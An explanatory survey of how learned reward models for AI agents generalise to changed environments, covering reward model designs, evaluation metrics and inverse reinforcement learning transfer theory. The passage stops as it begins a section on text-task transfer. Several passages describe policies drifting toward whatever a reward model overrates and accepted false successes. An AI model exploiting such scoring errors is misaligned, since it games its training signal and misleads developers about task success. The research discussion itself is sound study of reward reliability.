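# How well learned reward models for AI agents generalise to changing and unseen environments

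## What an agent reward model is and what can change around it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that tries to carry out an instruction by taking a series of actions and observing the result of each. It might click through a website, repair a codebase or steer a robot arm. An agent reward model is a separate model trained to score what the agent did. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, choose which attempts to train on, and reinforce good behaviour directly.

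The older way to score an agent is with a verifier, a hand-written program that checks whether a particular task was completed. Verifiers work well where they exist, but someone has to write one for each task, and many real tasks have no outcome that a program can check. Human graders are slow. Labelling 1,019 attempts at computer tasks for *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took roughly 800 hours of human work. A reward model is much cheaper per attempt, but it learns what success looks like from one collection of attempts and then has to score others, perhaps from a different environment or agent. Reward generalisation is the problem of whether its scores stay accurate on those other attempts.

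### One household task

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a set of household text games that researchers still use to test agents and reward models. One of the tasks is to put a hot potato on the countertop. The game starts by listing the furniture in the room. The agent then types commands, and the game prints a short reply to each one. In a good attempt, the agent goes to the fridge, opens it, takes the potato, carries it to the microwave, heats it, walks to the countertop and puts it down.

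The *policy* is the model that chooses the commands, and the *environment* is the game. The game keeps a *state*, which is a list of facts. For example, the agent is standing at the microwave, the microwave is closed and there is a mug inside. The *dynamics* are the rules that determine what state follows each action. Shridhar and colleagues wrote these rules in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. One rule replaces the fact "closed" with "open" when the agent opens the microwave. The agent sees only an *observation*, here a sentence that mentions the closed door but not the mug. The *trajectory* is the record of one attempt: the instruction, the observations, the actions and any reasoning the agent wrote down.

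The *reward* is a number that measures how well the attempt went. It can be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or give partial credit. Shridhar and colleagues count three conditions in the potato task (something was heated, a potato is on the countertop, a heated potato is on the countertop), so an agent that only puts a cold potato on the countertop earns a third of the credit.

The cold potato also shows why scoring is hard. The game prints the same sentence whether the agent puts down a hot potato or a cold one, so the reward model cannot tell success from failure by the last line. It has to check whether the agent gave a heating command several steps earlier. A failed attempt that the reward model accepts as a success is a *false success*.

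In the notation of Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, the game is a partially observable Markov decision process with a goal. Write g for the instruction, sₜ for the hidden state at step t, aₜ for the action and oₜ for the observation. The dynamics T produce the next state, a function Ω turns states into observations, and the policy π picks actions from what it has seen so far:

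sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)  oₜ = Ω(sₜ)  aₜ ~ π(· | g, o₀…oₜ, a₀…aₜ₋₁)

The true reward measures how close the state is to one that satisfies the goal. If φ(g) is such a state, then R(sₜ, g) = 1 − ‖sₜ − φ(g)‖, which reaches 1 when the agent gets there. The reward model f has to estimate that number from the record alone:

f(g, o₀…oₜ, a₀…aₜ) → r̂ₜ

R takes the hidden state as input, but the reward model f has to infer it. To do so, f relies on regularities in its training data. For example, it may have learned that the heat command makes things hot (a fact about T) or that a certain phrase means the door is closed (a fact about Ω). Many of the reward model's errors in new environments arise in this inference.

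### Forms of reward model

The simplest design replaces a language model's next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a number. If h is the model's internal representation of the trajectory and u is a learned vector, the score is their inner product, r̂ = ⟨u, h⟩. Training by regression minimises the mean squared difference between the score and a target value. A similar design keeps the next-word prediction layer. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer YES or NO to whether a coding agent resolved an issue, and uses p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO)) as the score.

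An implicit reward model does without a scoring layer. A developer trains a language model on trajectories with known outcomes, keeps a copy from before the training, and compares the probabilities that the two versions give to an action:

r(sₜ, aₜ) = β ln [ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here β is a fixed constant and sₜ is the record so far. An action that training made more likely gets a positive reward. Conveniently, labels for whole attempts are enough to produce scores for single steps. The drawback seems to be that the scores depend on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on the same chat data from the same six language models. The implicit models did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics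 and code. The proposed explanation is that raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a synonymous response unchanged, or even lower it. The study used chat responses rather than agent trajectories, but renaming an agent's "heat" command poses a rather similar problem.

A prompted judge needs no reward training. The developer gives a general-purpose model the instruction and the record, explains what counts as success, and asks for a verdict or a number. The judge's quality depends heavily on the underlying model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning, finds that how well a model judges is closely related to how well it reasons, based mostly on mathematics and coding tasks.

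Developers can also train the judge to reason before it scores. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a growing body of such work, in which models write critiques, plans or rubrics before giving a verdict. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents. It writes an analysis of the trajectory, then a critique of its flaws, then a score between 0 and 1. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 28,000 judgments written by a larger model, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on a second set of 90,000. No human labelled those trajectories, so the judge may well inherit the larger model's blind spots.

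Liu and colleagues report that judges which write before scoring usually choose among candidates better than number-only models built on the same base, but score more slowly. They also report that number-only models in particular do poorly on unfamiliar domains, difficulty levels and formats. Their evidence comes mainly from reasoning problems with no environment to interact with, so it is at best suggestive for agents.

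### Outcomes, steps and what the scores are for

An outcome reward is one score for the finished attempt. A process reward is a score for each step, though what that score should mean is less obvious. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels of *correctness*, which record whether the step was right in itself, from labels of *value*, which record how likely the attempt is to succeed from there. A correct step can have a low value. For example, if a policy nearly always skips the microwave, taking the potato out of the fridge is correct but has a low value, because the policy will probably fail later. The same step would have a high value under a more reliable policy.

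Value is usually estimated by experiment: let the policy continue from the step several times and average the results, as Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, do for simulated text tasks. In symbols,

V(sₜ) = expected final reward, starting from sₜ, when π chooses the actions and T determines what they do.

The definition includes both the policy and the dynamics. Progress through the attempt is a label that is easier to compute. Shen and colleagues score step t of an expert's T-step attempt as t/T, and every step of a random policy's attempt as 0.

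The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the top of the ranking matters. Step-by-step search also uses the reward model to score unfinished attempts. In beam search, the policy proposes several first actions, the reward model scores the resulting positions, and the program keeps the best few and samples several continuations of each. The scoring and selection repeat until all the surviving attempts have ended. The program must be able to copy or rewind the environment, which is easy in a text game and mostly impossible on a live website.

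Data filtering keeps the attempts that score above some threshold and trains the next policy on them, so the policy also learns from any failed attempts that the reward model mistook for successes. Reinforcement learning uses the score directly as a training signal. Fan and colleagues add 0.3 times their judge's score to a rule-based reward for a correct final answer, compare each attempt with the average of its group, and train the policy to make above-average attempts more likely. The whole range of scores matters in this case, including the scores for mediocre and failed attempts, and the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates.

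### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trace shifts to five parts of the interaction: the starting state, the way states produce observations, the way hardware and software execute the policy, the dynamics, and the reward. They treat timing separately, since any of these can change between training and use or during use. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule are part of the ordinary dynamics, so a shift occurs only when the rule changes.

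That taxonomy also does not count ordinary learning by the policy as a shift. This convention makes sense for testing a policy but is wrong for testing a reward model, because the policy produces much of the reward model's input. A new policy changes that input even if nothing in the kitchen has moved.

It helps to ask of each shift whether it alters the *correct* score of a given trajectory, or only makes the trajectory look unfamiliar.

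| What changes | In the potato task | Correct outcome score of a given trajectory | Correct value of a given step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The agent must cool a tomato instead | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Renamed actions | "heat" becomes "warm up" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New appearance | The game describes the same kitchen in other words | Unchanged, if the record still shows the same facts | Unchanged, on the same condition |
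| New dynamics | The microwave heats only when plugged in | Can change, if the result has to be inferred | Can change |
| Different policy | Another model types the commands | Unchanged | Can change |
| Different success rate | Nine attempts in ten fail, where six used to | Unchanged | Unchanged, if only the mix of attempts differs |
| Changed goal | A lukewarm potato no longer counts as hot | Can change | Can change |

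New instructions don't change the correct scores of old trajectories, because each trajectory includes its own instruction. The hot-potato attempt is still a success at the hot-potato task. Renaming doesn't change the correct score either, as long as the new names weren't already in use. But if existing names are swapped, so that "heat" now cools things, the same text describes different events, and its correct score can change.

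New dynamics are a difficult case because the same record can describe a success in one environment and a failure in another. For example, if a kitchen's microwave is unplugged but the game still prints that the agent heated the potato, the agent has failed, yet the text is identical to that of a success in the old kitchen. If the agent examines the potato before putting it down, ALFWorld states whether it is hot or cold, and the outcome can then be judged from the record without knowing the new rule. How much new dynamics disturb an outcome reward therefore depends on how much of the final state the record reveals. Step values lack this protection because they predict what later actions will do.

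Even a change in grading policy can change the goal. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any trajectory in which the agent had not obtained or checked its answer through the environment, even if the answer was right. Under a laxer standard, the same trajectories would pass.

If a change in the environment leaves the correct score the same, the old labels are still true, and a reward model that fails is scoring something familiar wrongly because it appears in a new form. More varied training data could in principle fix that. Some of the old labels become wrong, however, when the correct score changes. More data of the old kind will then make the model more confident in the wrong answer, so the fix has to include information about the new rule or goal.

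### Measuring the reward model

For verdicts of success or failure, four quantities do most of the work. *Success recall* is the share of true successes that the reward model accepts. *Failure recall* is the share of true failures that it catches. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, and *balanced accuracy* is the plain average of the two recalls. If p is the agent's true success rate, S the success recall and F the failure recall, then

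accuracy = p·S + (1 − p)·F

balanced accuracy = (S + F) / 2

The success rate p appears in the first formula but not the second. Studies of chat reward models often use "accuracy" differently, to mean the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the right order.

A reward model that outputs a number needs a threshold to turn that number into a verdict. Lowering the threshold accepts more successes but also more failures. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for computer-use agents, avoids picking a single threshold by sweeping across all of them and reporting the area under the resulting curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

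The natural measure for step rewards is *mean absolute error*, the average of |r̂ − r| over all scored steps, where r̂ is the predicted reward and r is the true reward. Shen and colleagues instead use the EPIC distance, which they compute as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards along a trajectory. The two measures can disagree. For example, a model that always outputs exactly half the true reward has an EPIC distance of zero, because the correlation is perfect, but its mean absolute error is about 0.25 on an attempt whose true reward climbs steadily from 0 to 1. This halving doesn't affect which of two steps in the same attempt scores higher, but it can push good steps below a fixed acceptance threshold.

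Accuracy's dependence on p causes a surprising amount of confusion. For example, a hypothetical judge with a success recall of 0.98 and a failure recall of 0.60 might grade 1,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds 43% of the time. The agent's success rate might then fall to 10%, say because the tasks got harder, while the judge stays the same.

| Per 1,000 attempts | Agent succeeds 43% of the time | Agent succeeds 10% of the time |
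|---|---|---|
| True successes accepted | 421 of 430 | 98 of 100 |
| Failures accepted (false successes) | 228 of 570 | 360 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 64% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded | 65% | 21% |

The judge's behaviour on successes and on failures is the same as before, so the 12-point drop in accuracy does not show that it generalised poorly. For anyone using the judge to filter training data, however, the problem is much worse than the drop suggests, since nearly four in five of the accepted attempts are now failures. Accuracy can also rise without any change in the judge. With an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, this judge would reach 90% accuracy. At a 10% success rate, a judge that rejects everything would also score 90%, with a balanced accuracy of 50%.

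The recalls in the example are close to those of an open-weight judge tested by Sun and colleagues, which had a success recall of 99.8% and a failure recall of 59.9% on a collection where 43% of attempts were successes. The arithmetic leaves out that recalls seldom stay constant. A weaker agent may make cruder mistakes that are easier to spot, and a stronger one may fail more convincingly. Comparing accuracy across two benchmarks therefore requires both recalls and the success rate on each benchmark.

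### Why a better agent is weak evidence of a better reward model

How much an agent improves when a reward model guides it depends on the agent as well as the reward model, yet many papers present the gain as proof that the reward model is accurate. Suppose the judge from the example looks at five independent attempts per task, all tasks are equally hard, and the agent submits one of the accepted attempts at random. An agent with a 43% success rate rises to about 65%, a gain of 22 points, while an agent with a 10% success rate rises to about 20%, a gain of 10 points. Part of the reason is that the weaker agent fails all five attempts on 59% of tasks, where even a perfect reward model would not help.

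Reward models that produce similar gains when choosing among an agent's attempts can also differ in quality, because this use tests only the top of their rankings. Shum and colleagues compared two models for software tasks that raised an agent's score by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used this way. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and the better model's scores matched the actual frequency of success about three times as closely. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the better model produced steady improvement, while the other made training collapse.

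High accuracy does not guarantee a large gain either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can improve very slowly even when the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. This happens when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those scores. Since the variance depends on what the policy tends to produce, one reward model can suit one policy and be nearly useless for another. They prove part of this only for simplified policies, and their experiments use language models of up to 8 billion parameters without an environment, but the argument does not seem to depend on chat.

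Measuring a reward model's accuracy directly requires trajectories whose correct scores are already known, ideally from the policy that will be in use. Shen and colleagues assembled 2,454 such trajectories from five text environments, with a reference reward at every step, so they could report a reward model's error separately from the success of the agent it guides.

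## Why a reward learned under one set of rules can fail under another

A learned reward should survive a change of environment better than a learned policy, but this requires conditions that a single training environment often doesn't meet. A policy only records what to do in each situation, so it goes wrong when an action stops having its usual effect. A reward describes the goal, which often stays the same when the environment changes. A developer could therefore learn a reward in one environment and use it to train a new policy in another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this argument to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and examine when it holds.

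Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with demonstrations by an expert and looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that maximises it. Engineers use the inverse method where good driving or robot control is easier to demonstrate than to define. In economics, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that predicting the effect of a tax on financial trades requires knowing what investors want, not just how they trade today.

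### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out such answers, much of the theory assumes that the expert maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness, λ times the entropy of its action choices. Such an expert takes every action sometimes but better actions more often, so its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

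Even this much information leaves the reward open. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later is worth γ times as much, and let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Rolland and colleagues start from an earlier theorem that the expert's policy π is optimal for the reward

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

whichever v one chooses. A world with 100 states leaves 100 numbers undetermined. The dynamics T also appear in the formula, so a wrong choice of v leaves a trace of the old environment in the learned reward.

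The general name for this ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Pick any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policy is optimal. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Without discounting, everything in the middle cancels, and the total for an attempt changes only by Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

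### The blocked route

Suppose an agent can reach a goal through room A or room C and receives a reward of 1 on reaching it, with no discounting. An expert uses both routes equally often, and a learning algorithm infers the original reward plus a shaping term whose potential is 5 in room A and 0 everywhere else. The learned reward is 5 for entering A and −4 for going from A to the goal. It is 0 for entering C and 1 for going from C to the goal.

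| Attempt | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Through A to the goal | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Through C to the goal | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Into A, with the way out blocked | 0 | 5 |

While both routes are open, the expert's behaviour cannot distinguish the two rewards. If someone then blocks the way out of A, the learned reward, though unchanged, gives the dead end a score of 5 and the other route a score of 1. An agent trained on this reward before the change would have performed perfectly, even though the reward's step scores had a mean absolute error of 2.5 over the four steps of the two routes.

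The failure depends on the agent never giving back the 5. With discounting, the shaping formula also penalises staying put. At γ = 0.9 it gives 4.5 for entering A and subtracts 0.5 for each step spent there, so if the agent is stuck forever, the discounted penalties exactly cancel the 4.5. A learned reward that included those penalties would do no harm. But the agent cannot get stuck in A in the original world, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about what the penalty for being stuck should be. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) describes a related fault in many software implementations, which implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an attempt ends and so bias the reward they learn.

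Shaping can also do harm when the learned reward depends only on the state and action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the shaping term is then γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s), where T(s, a) is the next state under the old dynamics. If turning left used to lead to A, it still earns the bonus for reaching A after the corridors have been swapped, because the reward scores the action instead of its result.

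### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, while the policy trains to produce steps that the classifier attributes to the expert. The classifier's estimate that a step came from the expert is

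D = eᶠ / (eᶠ + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

After training, the developer keeps g as the reward and discards h, which is meant to absorb the shaping. If a single function of the state and action replaces f, it converges on the expert's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse each action is than what the expert usually achieves from that state. That function is closer to a copy of the expert's policy than to a description of the goal.

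Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only learned reward transfers to all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state, the learned reward makes the expert optimal in the training environment, and the training dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Conversely, they prove that a reward that transfers to all dynamics must be state-only.

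The blocked-route world fails the linking condition. The start can lead to A or C, which links those two, but nothing links either of them to the goal. A state-only reward could therefore assign 5 to both A and C and −4 to the goal. Both routes would still total 1, and blocking A would again make the dead end look best. Letting the agent wait in any room fixes this, because A can then lead either to itself or to the goal, which links the two. If the reward in A were 5, an expert could collect it at every step by waiting there, so an expert that walks on shows that the reward is not 5.

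The experiments agree with the theory. In random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. After the dynamics changed, an agent trained on a state-and-action reward did only slightly better than one acting at random. In a small maze, the researchers moved the opening in a wall from one side to the other. Only the agent trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-and-action rewards still favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

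A harder test used a state-only reward learned from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. The robot's two front legs were then disabled and shrunk. An agent trained on the learned reward crawled on its hind legs and scored 130. A policy copied from the original robot scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. These scores measure the agents' performance, so the gap between 130 and 316 could come from errors in the learned reward or from difficulty training on it.

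*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) concludes that transfer with this method fails mainly because training is noisy. Earlier studies had found poor transfer, and some attributed it to the linking condition being too idealised. The paper replaces that condition with one on P, the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy: P − I, where I is the identity matrix, must have rank one less than the number of states. It shows that large random matrices meet this condition with high probability, and bases its conclusion on this result. It recommends one training algorithm for learning the reward and another for training the new agent.

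Their advice may well help in practice, but the argument for it looks incomplete. The blocked-route world, with an end state added after the goal, appears to meet the new condition, yet the state-only reward described above still fails there. Random matrices are also an easier case than real environments, because they let almost any state lead to almost any other.

State-only rewards also have drawbacks. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with no change of dynamics, Fu and colleagues' method scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-and-action reward. Arnob later found that a state-only reward gave the best imitation in a modified algorithm, so the lower score may not be inherent to state-only rewards. A more basic limit is that some instructions concern actions. "Heat the potato without using the microwave" is not a condition on the final state of the kitchen, unless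 that state includes a record of what the agent did.

### Learning from two environments

Watching experts pursue the same goal in two environments can also remove the ambiguity. In the blocked-route world, a demonstration after the change would go through C, which would rule out the reward that gives 5 for entering A.

Rolland and colleagues worked out exactly when two environments are enough. Each expert's policy fits a whole family of rewards, one for each choice of v, but the true reward has to belong to both families. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for every combination of state and action:

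[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)] = λ ln π₂(a | s) − λ ln π₁(a | s)

With |S| states, the unknowns are the 2|S| values of v₁ and v₂. Adding the same constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom remains. The experts' policies therefore determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1. A reward known up to a constant gives the optimal policy under any dynamics.

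The two environments don't have to differ much. On a grid of 100 squares, the condition held when the agent's moves were random 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. It also held for two experts in the same environment who discounted the future differently. It held in all 100 randomly generated worlds with 18 states each.

However, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. An expert who can't affect the weather never reveals how much they value sunshine. This often doesn't matter, because a new policy can't affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough for transfer to one particular new environment, namely that watching a further expert there would add no information about the reward. In a grid with 400 states and random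 wind, they could not identify the reward, but experts under four different wind patterns were enough to train an agent that was optimal under other patterns.

All this assumes that the researcher knows the experts' action probabilities exactly, whereas real demonstrations only give estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how wrong the learned reward can be as a result, using a world of two states in which the true reward is 1 for being in state 1. In one training environment the agent's actions don't affect where it ends up, and in the other they have a very small effect, in one state only. The rank condition holds, yet the exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly, because their actions make so little difference. In a new environment where the agent can choose whether to leave state 1, the learned reward makes it leave at every opportunity.

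Their remedy is to measure how different two environments are, instead of only checking whether they differ. For each dynamics, the possible shaping terms form a flat subspace within the space of all rewards. *Principal angles* describe the orientation of two such subspaces, much as one angle describes the orientation of two lines. The smallest angle is always zero, because constant rewards belong to both subspaces. The next one, θ₂, measures how well the two environments together separate the true reward from shaped versions of it. If each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any new environment the policy trained on that reward loses at most

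ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂ / 2)]

of the true objective, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Shrinking θ₂ from 90 to 10 degrees makes this bound about 66 times weaker.

A reward learned from a single expert provably transfers to new dynamics if the largest principal angle between the training and new dynamics is small. In a windy grid, rewards learned from two experts, one under a north wind and one under an east wind, transferred better to a south wind when the training winds were stronger, which made the angle between the two experts' dynamics larger.

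The large constants in the two-expert bound are a serious weakness. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, two of the bound's factors multiply to about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe a worst case. The theorem helps explain which pairs of environments are informative, but it seems unlikely that anyone would use it to certify a reward.

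### Why the impossibility results do not contradict the guarantees

Skalse and Abate (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that if the dynamics change even slightly in one state, the expert's behaviour under the old dynamics cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies under the new ones. The reward is only "partially identifiable", meaning that the evidence narrows it down to a set of rewards but not to a single one. On their measure of distance between rewards, which runs from 0 to 1, two rewards that explain the same behaviour in the old environment can be at distance 1 in the new one.

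Their proof lets the reward depend on where the agent lands, as well as on the state and action. One of their examples is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function assigns 1 to each of the three squares, and another assigns −1 to the square directly to the right and 2 to each diagonal one. Both average 1, so an expert on the slippery grid would behave identically under either. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent always lands directly to the right, where the first function gives it 1 and the second gives it −1.

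Rolland et al. and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule out this trick by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action, not on the square where the agent lands. Skalse and Abate note that their theorems about changed dynamics no longer apply under that restriction.

The closer the new dynamics are to the old, the larger the rewards must be for the change in probabilities to reverse the best policy. Skalse and Abate put no limit on the size of rewards, but the guarantee for nearby dynamics does, and its error grows with the square of the largest distance between two allowed rewards.

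They prove a similar result for a changed discount factor. Raising the reward for stepping into a state by γX and lowering the reward for the next step by X changes nothing for an agent that discounts by γ. But if γ was 0.99 in training and is 0.95 in use, then with X = 100, passing through that state becomes more attractive by 4. Since X can be arbitrarily large, this effect can outweigh the rest of the reward. Here a second training environment does help, because shaping that is undetectable in one environment can usually be detected in another.

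| Result | Demonstrations come from | Reward may depend on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | One environment with all states linked | State | Transfers to any dynamics |
| Rolland and colleagues | Two environments that meet the rank condition, with policies known exactly | State and action | Transfers to any dynamics |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, two experts | Two environments with θ₂ above zero, with policies known approximately | State and action, limited in size | Transfers to any dynamics, with an error that shrinks as θ₂ grows |
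| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, one expert | One environment | State and action, limited in size | Transfers to nearby dynamics, with some error |
| Skalse and Abate | One environment | State, action and next state, unlimited in size | No guarantee for any other dynamics |

The results are therefore compatible, but the positive ones assume things about the true reward that demonstrations can't confirm. As Skalse and Abate note, restricting the learned reward to some class helps only if the true reward belongs to that class.

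### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, a developer with a limited budget should choose them carefully. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm for choosing them. It suits cases where the environment is easy to change but expert time is expensive, such as a robotics lab that can easily change an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

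The algorithm starts with a finite set of dynamics and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. For each dynamics P, it calculates a matrix H_P that measures how much the optimal policy would change if the weights changed slightly. If a change in the weights would not affect the policy, no number of expert demonstrations under P can reveal that change. Potential shaping and states that the agent can't reach both cause this problem.

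During a *warm-up*, the algorithm requests demonstrations from each environment in turn, because its early estimate of the reward is too poor to guide the choice. It then switches to picking the dynamics with the largest *information gain*,

g(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H v)

where H is the sum of the matrices for all the demonstrations so far and v ranges over the directions in which the weights could change. The gain is large when P would reveal something about the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. After each request, the algorithm re-estimates the reward and recalculates the gains.

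The same quantity limits the transfer error. After the warm-up, the policy trained on the learned reward loses at most about g(P) times the squared uncertainty of the estimate. After n rounds of m demonstrations each, the worst loss over the whole set falls roughly as 1/(nm), at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments in the set. For dynamics outside the set, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that no environment in the set reveals. Reducing that term requires a better set of environments, because more demonstrations don't affect it.

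Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten dynamics, and the researchers measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. The ten dynamics differed from each other by similar amounts in some sets and by uneven amounts in others.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly different set | Worst loss × 100, unevenly different set |
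|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the last two rows, a reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment transferred worse than a policy copied from them. Rewards transferred better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Actively choosing those environments helped a lot when some were more informative than others, but only slightly when all were about equally informative.

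They also tried sets of 100 small mazes, where active choice did best. Without a warm-up, the algorithm did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The theorems cover only the version with a warm-up, which took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The researchers conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

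Many of the mazes the algorithm chose were impossible to solve. When an expert can't reach any goal, it wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. In the blocked-route world, this kind of demonstration would show that room A has no value of its own.

The experiments are small, and the method requires knowing the dynamics of each environment and solving for an optimal policy in it, which nobody could do for the live web. The principle of choosing environments by what they would reveal may still apply where the calculation is impossible.

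### From demonstrations to labelled attempts

Most agent reward models learn from attempts labelled as successes or failures. These labels give the total reward for an attempt directly, whereas an expert's behaviour only shows which actions are better than others. If the training data include an attempt that ends in room A and is labelled 0, the learned reward of 5 contradicts that label. A model that gives one score to a finished attempt also doesn't have to divide the credit among the steps, so it has fewer chances to learn a misleading division.

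Shaping remains a concern for step scores. Shen and colleagues' progress labels reward the agent for being partway along a route that worked, so a model trained on them might give half credit to an attempt that is halfway along a route that no longer reaches the goal. Implicit reward models may also be tied to the old rules. They score an action by how much training raised its probability, which is close to the quantity that Fu and colleagues found to be entangled with the old dynamics. The comparison is imperfect because implicit models can learn from failures as well as from an expert.

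*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that if people compare attempts by their expected reward, the comparisons give no information about how widely the reward varies around its average. This is usually harmless, because most reinforcement learning uses only the average.

With complete data, the remaining ambiguity would be harmless under new dynamics too. Skalse and Abate consider two rewards that agree on every comparison between probability distributions over trajectories, including trajectories the current environment could never produce. Such rewards can differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor, and they rank all policies the same way under any dynamics. This applies to the full form of shaping, in which every bonus the agent receives is later subtracted.

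Real training sets are far from complete because they contain only trajectories that the old dynamics allowed and some policy produced. In a simulator where the microwave always works, no labelled attempt includes a failed heating command, so the reward model can't learn from the labels to check whether the potato is hot. For models trained on labelled attempts, this missing coverage probably matters more than shaping. It resembles the extra term in Villin and colleagues' bound, which more data from the same environments can't reduce.

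The theorems also leave out errors in inferring the state, because they assume that the reward is a function of a known state. A language model has to infer the state from a partial record, and may misread an unfamiliar record even when its training data determine the right answer. In the blocked-route world, one labelled attempt that ends in A would correct a table of rewards. A neural reward model might need many such attempts, but a thousand more successful trips through A would not help it.

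## How reward models transfer between simulated text tasks

Xia and colleagues trained a reward model in three text environments and used it to guide agents in six others, where the tasks, dynamics and wording were all new. The training environments were Webshop (a simulated online shop), Alfworld (the household game) and Sciworld (science experiments in a text laboratory). The held-out environments were Babyai (moving through rooms and handling objects), Jericho (text adventures), Pddl (planning puzzles), Maze, tool queries (looking up weather, films and academic papers) and tool operations (editing to-do lists and spreadsheets).

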